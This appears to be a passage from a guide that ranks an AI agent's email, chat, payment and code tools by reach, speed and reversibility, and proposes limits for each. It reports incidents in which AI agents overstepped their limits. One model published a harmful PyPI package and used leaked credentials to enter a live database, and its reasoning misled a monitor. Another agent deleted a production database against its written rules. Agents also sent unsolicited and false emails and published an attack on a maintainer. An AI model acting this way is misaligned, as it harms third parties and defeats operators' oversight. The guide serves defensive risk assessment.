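Neither study shows how many people open an unsolicited email, believe it, act on it or forward it. The participants were paid and had agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas an email recipient can delete the message unread. An agent can make a direct request in an email, unlike the quiet chatbot, but it cannot answer an objection until the recipient replies.

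The AI Village emails provide a small count of real responses. Heifer International was the only charity to answer the agents promoting their benefits tool, and two of its staff replied separately to decline. Pike posted the email he received on the social network Bluesky with an angry comment, and discussions followed on Hacker News and Lobsters, two forums for programmers. Even if most recipients of a bad message do nothing, one may make it public, so the email entry for onward spread should list a public post as the worst case.

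The sheet doesn't need a separate value for persuasiveness, because ranking by reach captures the larger difference. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see online content tends to vary far more than its effect on each person.

### Email, team chat and public posts

A post in a closed team chat directly reaches only the chat's fixed set of members. Many services let the author or an administrator delete a post for everyone. The operator can look up exactly who could have seen a mistake, which is rarely possible with email.

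A chat can still waste a lot of time. Tekofsky describes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* how one agent invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. The other agents in the group chat believed it, and the group lost more than eight hours. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, two agents told to respond to each other's chat messages kept doing so for at least nine days.

Information can also leave a chat if its members have other tools. After Heifer declined the AI Village agents' benefits tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had "validated" it. They repeated and embellished the claim in dozens of emails to outsiders. If an office assistant's chat includes agents that can send email, the operator should count the outsiders those agents can email among the people a message might reach.

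Public posts have no fixed limit on reach. In its first weeks, Moltbook had 2.6 million registered agents, any of which might have read a post there. Most posts on any network get far fewer readers, but the author can't choose those readers or retrieve copies of the post. After the email deletion described earlier, the agent posted its own account on Moltbook. By the next day, another agent had put the first on a public list of "arrests" for supposedly stealing credentials.

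A post can also harm someone who never reads the site. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent, which then published an attack on him (Shambaugh's account, linked in Willison, 2026). An email with the same text would have reached the people the agent chose, but anyone who searches for his name may find a public page.

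Public posting ranks first by maximum reach, email second and closed chat third. Closed chat can rank above email if the chat has thousands of members and the email tool can send only to a few colleagues.

### What each limit changes and what it costs

An operator can lower the values for email without removing the tool. The delay and the cap in this table are examples.

| Limit | Values it changes | Cost in usefulness |
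|---|---|---|
| The agent writes drafts and a person sends them | Calls per hour fall to the person's reading speed, and the first effect waits until the person acts | Somebody must read every message, so 60 drafts at a minute each take an hour |
| Ten-minute delay before sending | Time to first effect rises to ten minutes | Every reply is late, and the delay helps only if somebody can notice a problem and cancel |
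| Allow-list of recipients | Parties per call fall to the people on the list, and onward spread may fall if they are all colleagues | The assistant cannot answer a new customer |
| Cap of 20 recipients an hour | Parties per call and calls per hour both fall, because together they cannot exceed 20 deliveries an hour | A notice to 200 customers takes ten hours |

None of these limits lengthens the recall window after delivery, although a delay gives the operator similar protection beforehand.

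The cap must count recipients rather than messages. An assistant that can send 120 emails an hour, each to 100 recipients, could make 6,000 deliveries in the half hour before somebody stops it. With a cap of 20 recipients an hour, it could make at most 20, even if it used the whole allowance at once. If the software also spaced deliveries three minutes apart and held each for ten minutes, only about seven would go out before the operator cancelled the rest.

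Each of the automatic limits would have missed one or more of the real cases. The cap would not have stopped the email to Pike, because the agent was sending only about four emails an hour, but an allow-list would have. An allow-list made from Boyd's contacts would have let through all 500 messages to him and his wife, where a cap would have helped. The same goes for the false accusation sent to an agent's contact list. An operator who can use only two of the limits should probably choose an allow-list and a cap, since they fail in different cases.

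Human review could have caught all of these messages, but only if the agent could not bypass it. AI Village first told its agents not to send unsolicited messages. It later added a tool for requesting approval, because agents often overestimated or ignored their messages' value to recipients. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the process. The agent submits the recipient and the text, and a person approves the request only if the message would be of substantial value to the recipient.

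The agents are told to use this tool, but they still have a browser and their own mail accounts. Willison notes that closing those accounts would not be enough, because an agent could sign up for free webmail. For the office assistant, the operator should enforce approval in the software that sends the mail and apply the same restrictions to the web-form and code tools.

AI Village also exempts from approval replies to people who write first and messages to AIs outside the project. Both exemptions save work, but the first lets a stranger get an unreviewed answer by starting the conversation, and the second could let self-copying instructions spread to other AIs. An office could exempt only replies to known customers.

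### The score sheet for email and chat

These entries apply to the office assistant before the operator adds any of the four limits. They assume that the host software allows 120 calls an hour and that the team chat has 12 members, including the two contractors. An operator should replace every assumption with a setting or a test result.

| Channel and value | Entry | What has been measured | What is assumed |
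|---|---|---|---|
| Email: parties per call | 100, or more if an address is a mailing list | An agent wrote to its full contact list in the study by Shapira and colleagues, but the number of recipients is not known | The mail service's recipient limit |
| Email: calls per hour | 120 | About 4 for an agent that clicked through Gmail, in Willison's reconstruction | The host software's limit |
| Email: time to first effect | Under a minute | Matching times in two mailboxes, for one email | Other services deliver as quickly |
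| Email: recall window | None after delivery | Recipients responded within minutes in one case | The service has no recall that works outside the company |
| Email: onward spread (m) | 0.2, with a public post as the worst case | One recipient made an email public; no forwarding rate | The average of 0.2 |
| Chat: parties per call | 12 | Nothing, but the membership list gives the exact number | The size of the team |
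| Chat: calls per hour | 120 | No maximum rate | The host software's limit |
| Chat: time to first effect | A few seconds | Nothing | The speed of the chat service |
| Chat: recall window | One minute | Nothing | An administrator can delete posts, and nobody reads them sooner |
| Chat: onward spread (m) | 0.1, or more if members include agents with email | A false claim passed from a group chat into dozens of emails; no average rate | The average of 0.1 |

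## Payments

Most payments go to a single payee, so they differ less in reach than in how long the payer has to get the money back. That can be several months or no time at all, depending on the payment system.

### From instruction to settlement

Suppose the office assistant pays a $2,000 invoice. The payment goes through five stages:

1. The model requests the payment tool and gives a payee, an amount and a reference.
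2. The host software checks the request against the operator's limits and passes it to a bank or payment company.
3. The payer's bank or card issuer checks the account and approves or refuses the payment.
4. The banks exchange the details and work out what they owe each other.
5. The banks settle, meaning that money moves between them, and the payee's bank credits the payee.

The operator fully controls only the first two stages. With a card, the effects start at stage 3, because a seller can ship the goods as soon as the issuer approves the payment, a day or more before settlement. An instant transfer completes every stage within seconds.

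The recall window also depends on who starts the transfer. With a card or a bank debit, the payee's side collects the money (a pull payment). The payer may never have agreed to it, so the rules allow time to object. With a wire, an instant transfer or a stablecoin (a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar), the payer sends the money, and banks generally treat the order as the payer's own decision.

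### Who can reverse a payment in the United States

The rules below apply in the United States and differ in other countries. The credit-card rule is *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Rules for ordinary bank payments come from Nacha, which governs the ACH network that carries them. Nacha's *Which 60 Days is It?* explains when a consumer's bank can send back a debit, and its *Reversals and Enforcement* explains when a sender can correct its own mistake. The settlement times and the last three rows describe how these systems usually work, so an operator should check them against its own bank's or wallet provider's terms.

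| Payment | Usual time to settle | Who can reverse it | Until when | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit card | One to three days, after approval in seconds | The card issuer, after a written notice from the cardholder | The notice must arrive within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge | Unauthorised charge, goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed, accounting error |
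| Bank debit from a consumer's account | Up to two banking days | The consumer's bank | 60 days from settlement | The consumer did not authorise it |
| Bank payment sent by mistake | Up to two banking days | The sender, through its bank | Five banking days from settlement | Duplicate, wrong recipient, wrong amount or wrong date |
| Instant transfer | Seconds | Nobody by right, though the sender can ask for the money back | No fixed period | The recipient agrees |
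| Wire | Minutes to hours | The sender's bank may be able to cancel it before the next bank accepts it; after that, the recipient usually has to agree | Often minutes | Cancellation or agreement |
| Stablecoin | Seconds to minutes | Only the recipient, by sending it back; some issuers can freeze tokens | No fixed period | The recipient agrees; for a freeze, usually a legal order |

A card issuer has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve a dispute. Wire transfers have less protection, even when consumers send them. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z* lists them as an exception to the error procedures of Regulation E, the main US rule on consumers' electronic payments.

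### When an agent's mistake is not a billing error

A long deadline for disputing a payment does not help if the mistake fits none of the permitted grounds. Suppose an agent orders 100 chairs when the user wanted ten. The seller delivers all 100, so the user probably cannot dispute the payment on the ground that the goods did not arrive as agreed.

A user may not be able to dispute an AI agent's purchase as unauthorised. The CFPB's definition of unauthorised use excludes charges by a person with "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card, and leaves the question of who has that authority to state or other law. The rule doesn't mention AI agents, but a user who gives an agent a card to shop with has a weak case for calling its purchases unauthorised, and may have to rely on the seller's returns policy.

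The rule for bank payments suits simple agent errors better. If the assistant pays the wrong supplier, pays twice or adds a zero to the amount, the company can ask its bank for a reversal. The reversal must be available to the recipient's bank within five banking days, so a payment that settles on a Monday can normally be reversed until the following Monday. Staff who check the account every day would catch the error in time, but those who check at the end of the month might not. Even a reversal sent in time can fail if the recipient has already emptied the account. If the assistant pays a convincing but fraudulent invoice, the money goes to the intended payee in the intended amount, so none of the rule's grounds for reversal clearly applies.

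Companies also tend to have less time than consumers to get a payment returned. For example, when somebody misuses a reversal to take money from an account, Nacha gives the bank 60 days to return the debit for a consumer account, but only until the second banking day for a business account. The credit-card rule also covers consumers, so an operator with a company card would need to look in the card agreement for its dispute rights.

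Each repeated payment has its own return window. In Nacha's example, a gym takes $50 a month without permission from January to June. If the customer notices on 5 July, the customer's bank can return only the May and June debits, or $100 of the $300. It may still be able to claim older debits from the gym's bank, but such a claim is much less certain than a return. According to Nacha's *Limitation on Warranty Claims*, these claims can go back two years, and also cover the first 95 days of unauthorised debits.

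### Signed limits on what an agent can buy

Because many payments are hard to undo, developers have concentrated on limiting what an agent can pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay.

If the user is present, they approve the final basket and the payment directly. If not, they sign "open" mandates containing limits, and the agent later fills in the details. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* illustrates this with a pair of limited-edition shoes:

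1. An ordinary screen, with no AI model behind it, shows the user the limits. The user agrees to spend up to $200 at one named shop and signs.
2. The agent finds the shoes for $199, and the shop signs the basket.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact basket and price.
4. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment against the limits and issues a payment token for it.
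5. The shop checks that the basket is within the limits, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that basket.
6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

The open mandates in the example expire after an hour. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. It also requires ordinary code to do all the checking, even if a participant uses an AI model for other work, because the agent is "a potential attacker". If a hijacked agent asks for a $900 television, the card company should therefore refuse to issue a token.

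AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines several kinds of limit, which correspond closely to the values on the score sheet.

| Limit | What it restricts | What it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed payees | Whom the agent can pay | The number of people it can reach |
| Amount range | The size of one payment | The loss per call |
| Budget | The total over repeated payments | The total loss |
| Recurrence | How often the agent can pay, and how many times | Calls per hour |
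| Execution date | The first and last day for the payment | The time in which anything can go wrong |

The mandates don't lengthen the recall window. AP2 doesn't cover how disputes are handled, and supplies only evidence of what each side saw and signed. That evidence can help a user whose agent exceeded its limits, but it can also help a seller show that the user authorised a purchase, which makes an unwanted purchase within the limits harder to dispute. An operator should therefore set the limits to an amount it can afford to lose.

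### Caps that allow more than they seem to

A limit on each payment does not limit the total. If an agent can make 120 payments an hour of up to $200 each, and somebody stops it after half an hour, it could have spent 60 × $200 = $12,000. Adding a total budget of $1,000 would limit it to five payments of that size. This budget is like the allowance in Muruaga's scheme, but counted in dollars.

A budget only works if someone keeps a running total. AP2 requires whoever checks the payment to add up all earlier payments under the same mandate. It also forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the last one, so that one authorisation can't be used to pay for several baskets. The shopping agent itself has to follow this second rule, so an operator worried about hijacking should make sure that the card company also keeps count.

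Budgets for separate payees can also add up. Dakota, which provides stablecoin wallets, distinguishes a budget shared by all payees from a cap on each one, and warns that confusing them is the most common way to authorise more than intended. For example, three payees with a monthly cap of $10,000 each can receive $30,000 in total, and adding a fourth raises that to $40,000 without anyone changing a cap. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the rule also sets a total amount or a total number of payments. Its amount caps include fees, so a $100 payment with a $10 fee uses $110 of the cap.

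AP2's documentation is unclear about the units for spending limits. It defines the maximum for one payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples is 100.50. It gives no unit for the budget, and the example there is 1000.00. If a developer writes a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents and the card company's software reads the number as dollars, the agent can spend $100,000. An operator can catch this error by trying a payment slightly above the cap on a test account and checking whether the software refuses it.

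### Agent payments in late 2026

Agents were spending real money by late 2026, while some of the standards for controlling them were still drafts. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that Meta described shopping as the most common use of its Muse agent, with purchases averaging over $200. Ten million people in the US had downloaded the app in 40 days. Visa had announced live purchases by agents in July.

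Google announced AP2 in September 2025. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. The original design had three mandates (intent, cart and payment), so older guides don't match the current version, 0.2. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards, whose working groups are still developing it. AP2 was built first for pull payments such as cards, and its roadmap includes instant bank transfers and digital currencies. Its published samples also include x402, a separate protocol for paying online, usually in stablecoins.

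The card industry is working on its own rules. EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip-card specifications, has released for comment a draft framework for card payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer had authorised the agent to do, information they don't routinely share today. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) describes another project to set common standards for identifying shopping agents while each company keeps its own risk controls.

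An operator shouldn't wait for one of these protocols to become the standard. PYMNTS expects the industry to combine several of them (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026). Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry has not yet agreed how to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction. In the meantime, a budget that the operator's bank, card issuer or wallet provider enforces is useful whichever protocol the seller supports.

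### More payment tools, few documented losses

Stein counted 47 public MCP servers with payment capabilities in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. This 34-fold increase is close to the 36-fold growth in public tools of all kinds, so payment tools do not seem to be growing faster than other tools. Stein describes the servers as able to execute payments, but the count may include some that cannot, because the chart behind it covers servers with any payment tool.

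Stein's scale of payment autonomy is useful for sorting these tools:

- Level 1 only shows information, such as past invoices.
- Level 2 creates a payment request or link for somebody else to act on.
- Level 3 pays through another company, such as Stripe or PayPal.
- Level 4 pays directly, for example on a blockchain.

At level 3, an intermediary company may be able to refuse an agent's payment, while at level 4 there may be nobody who can. Stein found a trend towards direct cryptocurrency payments, which concern regulators, who have less oversight of them and fewer ways to reverse a mistake. An AI model sorted the servers into these levels, and six human checkers agreed with it 83% of the time.

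The count was part of a monitoring trial with the UK's financial authorities, including the Bank of England. New tools can show how agents' use is changing before payment statistics do, which can help the authorities decide which firms to interview or ask for usage data. The trial does not show how much money agents move. Stein suggests next measuring agents' share of all transactions and how concentrated and similar their payments are.

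There is much less evidence of actual losses. Stein cites cases in which criminals manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, but doesn't say how fast the transfers were or how much anyone recovered. These cases are good evidence that a hijacked agent can send real money, but an operator has to rely on the payment system's rules to judge speed and recovery.

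### Should payments rank first?

Many people would rank payments first because a bad one costs money immediately. This is reasonable for an agent with an uncapped wallet, which can send its whole balance to a stranger in one call. A limit on calls per hour wouldn't prevent that, and there is effectively no time to recall the payment.

Payments look much less dangerous when ranked by reach. At 120 calls an hour, the office assistant could pay 60 people in half an hour, but its email tool could make 6,000 deliveries. The operator can also set a maximum loss for a payment in advance, whereas no mail server setting can guarantee that a leaked file will do less than $1,000 of damage.

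For any tool that moves money, the operator should add a sixth line to the score sheet for the maximum loss. Otherwise a $5 payment and a $50,000 payment would get the same values.

A spending cap is less effective at limiting what an agent can do with the money, because even a small budget may be enough to regain a channel that the operator had closed. An agent that can pay anyone could rent a server, open an account with a bulk-mail service or hire a person. In one incident, a model sought money for a phone number, which many services require before they open an account. A list of allowed payees is better protection, provided that none of them sells such services. An operator should also keep the cap to limit losses.

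Many agents run on the same few models, so they may react to the same news in the same way, and faster than people would. No single operator can remove this risk. Stein describes a possible "agent bank run", in which simultaneous withdrawals leave a bank short of cash. Individual caps would help only a little, since ten million agents with a limit of $200 each could still move $2 billion. Stein calls such risks mostly theoretical and says they have not materialised. They are a good reason for regulators to monitor agents' payments, but they shouldn't change how one office ranks its tools.

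Payments should therefore rank first only if the agent can spend a large balance without a cap, through a system that cannot reverse payments. The office assistant is currently close to this because it can pay anyone from the company account, although simple errors in its bank payments can be corrected within five banking days.

### The score sheet for a card and a wallet

The card in this example allows up to $200 per payment and $1,000 per month, and works with only 20 listed suppliers, none of which sells communication or computing services. The wallet holds $50,000 in stablecoins and can pay any address. These limits and the rate of 120 calls an hour are assumptions. Nobody has measured onward spread for payments.

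| Value | Capped card | Uncapped wallet | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties per call | 1 | 1, or more if the wallet allows batch payments | How each system usually works |
| Calls per hour | 120 until the budget runs out, which takes five payments at the maximum size | 120 | The host software's limit and the card's budget |
| Time to first effect | Seconds | Seconds to minutes | Usual approval and settlement times, which the operator should test |
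| Recall window | None by right if the seller delivers what the agent ordered; 60 days from the statement for a billing error on a consumer card | None | The CFPB's rule for the card, and the usual design of stablecoins for the wallet |
| Onward spread (m) | About 0 | About 0 for an ordinary payment, but no fixed limit if the money buys a new channel | Judgement |
| Maximum loss | $1,000 a month | $50,000 | The card's budget and the wallet's balance |

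## Running and publishing code

A code tool can do whatever the environment it runs in allows, whereas a payment tool can only move money. The same few lines of code may be harmless on one machine and delete a company's records on another. An operator therefore can't give all "code execution" a single rank, and has to find out which of four settings the agent's code runs in before ranking it.

### Four settings

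| Setting | What the code can touch | Whom one call can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed machine | Its own files | Nobody, until someone takes a file out and uses it |
| Machine with internet access | Any server that answers | Whoever runs those servers |
| Machine with live credentials | Systems that people are using, such as a customer database | Everyone who relies on those systems |
| Machine that can publish code | A public registry, the store from which other computers install packages of reusable code | Everyone who installs the package |

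An agent on a sealed machine can write a bad program, but the program can't affect anyone else until a person takes it out and runs it. The operator can first inspect it for as long as necessary.

When code has internet access, its reach depends on how many servers it contacts, and a limit on tool calls hardly restricts that. One call can start a program that contacts ten new servers a second and reaches 6,000 in ten minutes, while the host software counts only one call. The operator therefore needs to limit network traffic.

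If an agent has live credentials, one request may affect everyone who relies on a system. An allow-list of sites gives little protection, because the harmful request goes to a site the agent needs for its work.

Published code can affect people the agent never contacts, because their computers download it, often automatically. A proposed change to someone else's open-source project is a milder case, since it spreads only if the maintainers accept it.

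The office assistant's code tool can contact a short list of permitted sites, so it falls between a sealed machine and one with open internet access. A database password in a file the tool can read would give it live credentials, and a registry login would let it publish code. An agent can therefore move from one of these settings to another during a session without anyone changing the configuration.

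### A security test that reached the public

In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 started on a supposedly sealed machine and reached all three other settings. It was taking a capture-the-flag test, which requires a model to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the machine was connected. The model decided to publish a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company in the exercise to install it.

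It needed several other things before it could publish:

1. PyPI requires an account, and to open one the model needed an email address.
2. To get an email address, it needed a phone number.
3. It found no free phone number, so it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, including a search for cryptocurrency. All of them failed.
4. It went back a step, found a free email provider that worked and opened a PyPI account.
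5. It published the package, in three versions.

Getting the account took the model far more work than deciding what to do. In Anthropic's timeline of the run's 1,881 actions, the model had settled on its plan by action 69, but the package didn't go online until around action 1,400.

To publish, the model needed email, which required a phone number, which cost money. The lack of money only delayed it, because it found a free substitute one step earlier in that chain. An operator who relies on one closed channel to keep another closed should check for free alternatives. Blocking uploads to the registry is more dependable, because every route to publication ends there.

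PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. In that time, 15 real systems installed and ran it. In July, Anthropic identified one of them as a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. By September, Anthropic believed that all 15 were such scanners, so the package may never have reached an ordinary developer.

Even so, one company's scanner leaked login credentials when it installed the package, and the model used them to get into the company's live database. Taking down the package could not make those credentials secret again. The model was preparing another harmful package when the session timed out.

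### Operational failure or recklessness

Even in July, when Anthropic still considered its incidents mainly an operational failure, it criticised how far Mythos 5 went. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the calendar showed 2026.

By September, Anthropic blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript to see what would have changed the model's behaviour.

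In one experiment, separate copies of the model reviewed each result from the run in isolation and classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified this in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions.

Another experiment reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. In about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, the model said that its target might be real. But it still went ahead about 45% of the time, the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing there. Even then, in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish.

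This is good evidence that the model did not simply lack information. It is weaker evidence about what the model believed, because AI graders sorted most of the answers and the reruns began partway through a session that had already gone wrong. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity for signs of hidden doubt, but considers those results inconclusive on their own.

The model stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a message restricting it to the systems named in its task, but only 40% of the time when that message came three turns earlier. An instruction to stay within certain systems therefore shouldn't lower any value on the score sheet. Whichever explanation is right, Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the machines had been properly isolated.

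Monitoring also works better when it covers actions as well as reasoning. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 run, because the model's arguments led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

Anthropic's three other incidents happened in the same kind of test:

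- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and gained access to several hundred rows of live data.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into outside systems, but stopped after it recognised a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in a January 2026 run that Anthropic found in a later search of its transcripts, broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

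Letting an agent give up may help. When Anthropic reran the research model's session with a command for ending the task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of losing its original target. The command takes almost no effort to add, but the evidence comes from one model in one situation.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Mythos 5 was also the model in the UK AI Security Institute's incident, where it was meant to have internet access.

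### A database deleted in nine seconds

Mythos 5 had to obtain credentials for a live system, but coding agents often have them already because developers leave keys in files on the same machine. In April 2026, the founder of PocketOS, whose software handles bookings and payments for car-rental businesses, described how this led to an agent destroying the company's production data (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The hosting company, Railway, confirmed the main facts (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

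1. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment when it came across a mismatch between credentials.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
3. It searched for a key that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this key to add and remove web domains.
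4. The key gave access to the whole Railway account. Railway's software accepted the request and immediately deleted the volume, which held the live customer database.
5. The same request removed the volume's backups from PocketOS's reach.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

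Crane blames Railway for issuing keys with no limits. Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed, including some limited to a single project, but admits that Railway did not make the choice obvious. On either account, a key that PocketOS considered minor could delete everything.

The backups failed because the same request could also delete them. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) discusses what is evidently the same case and concludes that the live data and the backups had only looked separate. A backup protects against a mistaken deletion only if the login that can delete the data cannot also delete the backup.

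Railway later restored the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported, although Jarmak writes that the backups could not be recovered. It looked that way at first, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate disaster copies at another site, but doesn't say whether the restored data came from them. PocketOS could not have restored the data by itself, so an operator shouldn't count this kind of rescue as a recall window.

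Crane noticed quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The short detection delay didn't help because the recall window was zero. If the deletion had gone through Railway's website, PocketOS would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added the same 48-hour window to the route the agent used. The same action may be reversible through one route but not another, so an operator has to test the recall window through the route the agent uses.

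The agent was also working under written rules against destructive commands. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed. That account may be accurate, but a model can produce a plausible explanation whatever the real cause was. The deletion shows that the written rules did not limit what the key could do.

Jarmak recommends giving an agent a read-only login by default. For each change, a person or a separate system grants a temporary permission that covers one action on one target. No login the agent can reach, even indirectly through a key that can create other keys, should be able to delete backups or shorten the time they are kept. Broad reading rights and narrow writing rights are a sensible compromise, because an agent that can't see the state of a system has to guess.

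The operator can test these limits by trying to delete something with the ordinary login, which should fail. The operator can then use the temporary permission to try the approved change and a similar but unapproved one. Only the approved change should succeed.

A live system can also spread harm to other agents that use it. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that one malicious service shared by ten coding agents affected an average of 8.5 to 9.9 of them, depending on the model.

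### Packages that people already use

The package that Mythos 5 published was new, so it had no existing users. An agent that can update an established package can reach many more people. In March 2026, attackers used a leaked publishing key to put harmful versions of litellm, a popular Python package, on PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* on the litellm and telnyx attacks (2026) records more than 119,000 downloads of these versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them.

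That is about 780 downloads a minute, or 47,000 in an hour. The package from Mythos 5 reached 15 systems in about the same time, roughly 3,000 times fewer. The comparison is approximate, because one machine may download a package repeatedly, but it shows that a publishing tool's reach depends mostly on who already installs the package.

The first report of the litellm attack came after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI blocked the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later. The harmful code ran as soon as a machine installed it, so withdrawing the package could not protect machines that already had it. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations were set to take the newest version automatically. The others were protected because they were already set to use a specific older version.

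PyPI now advises developers to set a "cooldown", so that their computers ignore any version less than, say, three days old. This would have protected them from both the litellm attack and a similar one on telnyx, which lasted 3 hours and 42 minutes. But urgent security fixes also arrive late unless developers exempt them. Cooldowns also rely on someone else finding the problem first. Scanners like the 15 that installed the Mythos 5 package can do this, but PyPI also received 13 reports about litellm from concerned users, and fewer people would notice a problem if everyone waited.

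A cooldown protects the office assistant when it installs other people's packages, but it does much less to limit the spread of what an agent publishes, because the publisher cannot make other people use a cooldown.

### A package attack that copied itself

The 2025 attacks on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, by self-copying malware known as Shai-Hulud show how far published code can spread without an AI agent making decisions. The malware followed a fixed routine. When a developer installed an infected package, the malware stole any credentials it could find. If these included an npm login, it added itself to the developer's own packages and published them.

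The first wave came in September. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported over 500 infected packages. The second wave, on 24 November, is better documented.

| Measure | November wave |
|---|---|
| Infected packages | 796 |
| Normal downloads of those packages | Over 20 million a week |
| Packages infected through one stolen login | Up to 100 |
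| GitHub users whose data leaked | Over 500, in more than 150 organisations |
| Time from first to last infected package | Under 15 hours |

The start time comes from *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2025), which dates the first infection to 03:16 GMT. The malware reached a second organisation's packages within about 55 minutes and a third's roughly an hour later. The other figures are from Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025). Datadog saw the last infected package appear at 18:00 and suggests that npm may have acted to stop the spread. Datadog also treats the number of GitHub users as a minimum.

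The 20 million weekly downloads indicate the possible audience, not the number of victims. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* found over 30,000 online folders of stolen data. About 24,000 contained a file describing the infected machine, and only about half of those files were unique. That suggests about 12,000 distinct infected environments, though one machine can produce several different files.

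These figures don't give a reliable value for onward spread. If the attack started with 37 packages, as the published timeline suggests, and ended with 796, the formula for total reach gives an m of about 0.95. But the formula assumes that the spread died out by itself. If npm cut it short, the true value was higher, perhaps well above 1. Attackers may also have broken into some of the later organisations separately, which would make the true value lower.

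Wiz traced more than 60% of infections to two packages, a concentration that an average would hide. Removing those two early would have prevented much of the damage. Only 23% of infections were on developers' own machines. Most of the rest were on automated systems that build and test software, which install packages without anyone watching.

More than six days after the packages were removed, infected machines were still uploading stolen data, and over 60% of the leaked npm logins still worked. One infected package had also spread to a Java registry that automatically copies some npm packages. An operator who withdraws a bad package also has to cancel every login it may have exposed and look for copies elsewhere.

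An agent with a publishing login could cause at least this much spread by releasing similar code, whether or not it intended to. Unlike the malware, which could only follow a fixed routine, the agent could also change its approach when something fails, as Mythos 5 did with its email account.

To prevent this kind of spread, the CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) recommends keeping publishing credentials away from any environment that runs untrusted code. A coding agent's machine is such an environment, because the agent installs other people's packages and runs programs that nobody has reviewed. PyPI adds that publishing systems should use credentials that expire quickly, and that these systems can require a person to approve each release.

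### The score sheet for the four settings

The sheet assumes that the host software allows 120 calls an hour. The largest entries are based on one model's scan of 9,000 targets, the nine-second deletion, and the range from 15 installations of an unknown package to 119,000 downloads of a popular one. The other entries are estimates that an operator should replace with test results.

| Value | Sealed machine | Internet access | Live credentials | Publishing |
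|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties per call | 0 | Thousands | Everyone who relies on the system | Everyone who installs the package |
| Calls per hour | 120, with no outside effect | 120, each able to send thousands of requests | 120, but one is enough | 120, but one is enough |
| Time to first effect | No effect until someone uses the output | Under a second | Seconds | Seconds for a popular package, longer for a new one |
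| Recall window | Until someone uses the output | None for data already sent | None, unless the provider delays deletions | None on machines that have installed the package |
| Onward spread (m) | 0 | About 0, unless a site publishes what it receives | Read from a map of the systems and agents that depend on this one | Possibly above 1 if the code collects publishing logins |

The most effective change depends on the setting. For a sealed machine, it is checking that the machine is actually sealed. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet before its tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

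| Setting | Change that lowers the scores most | Effect | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
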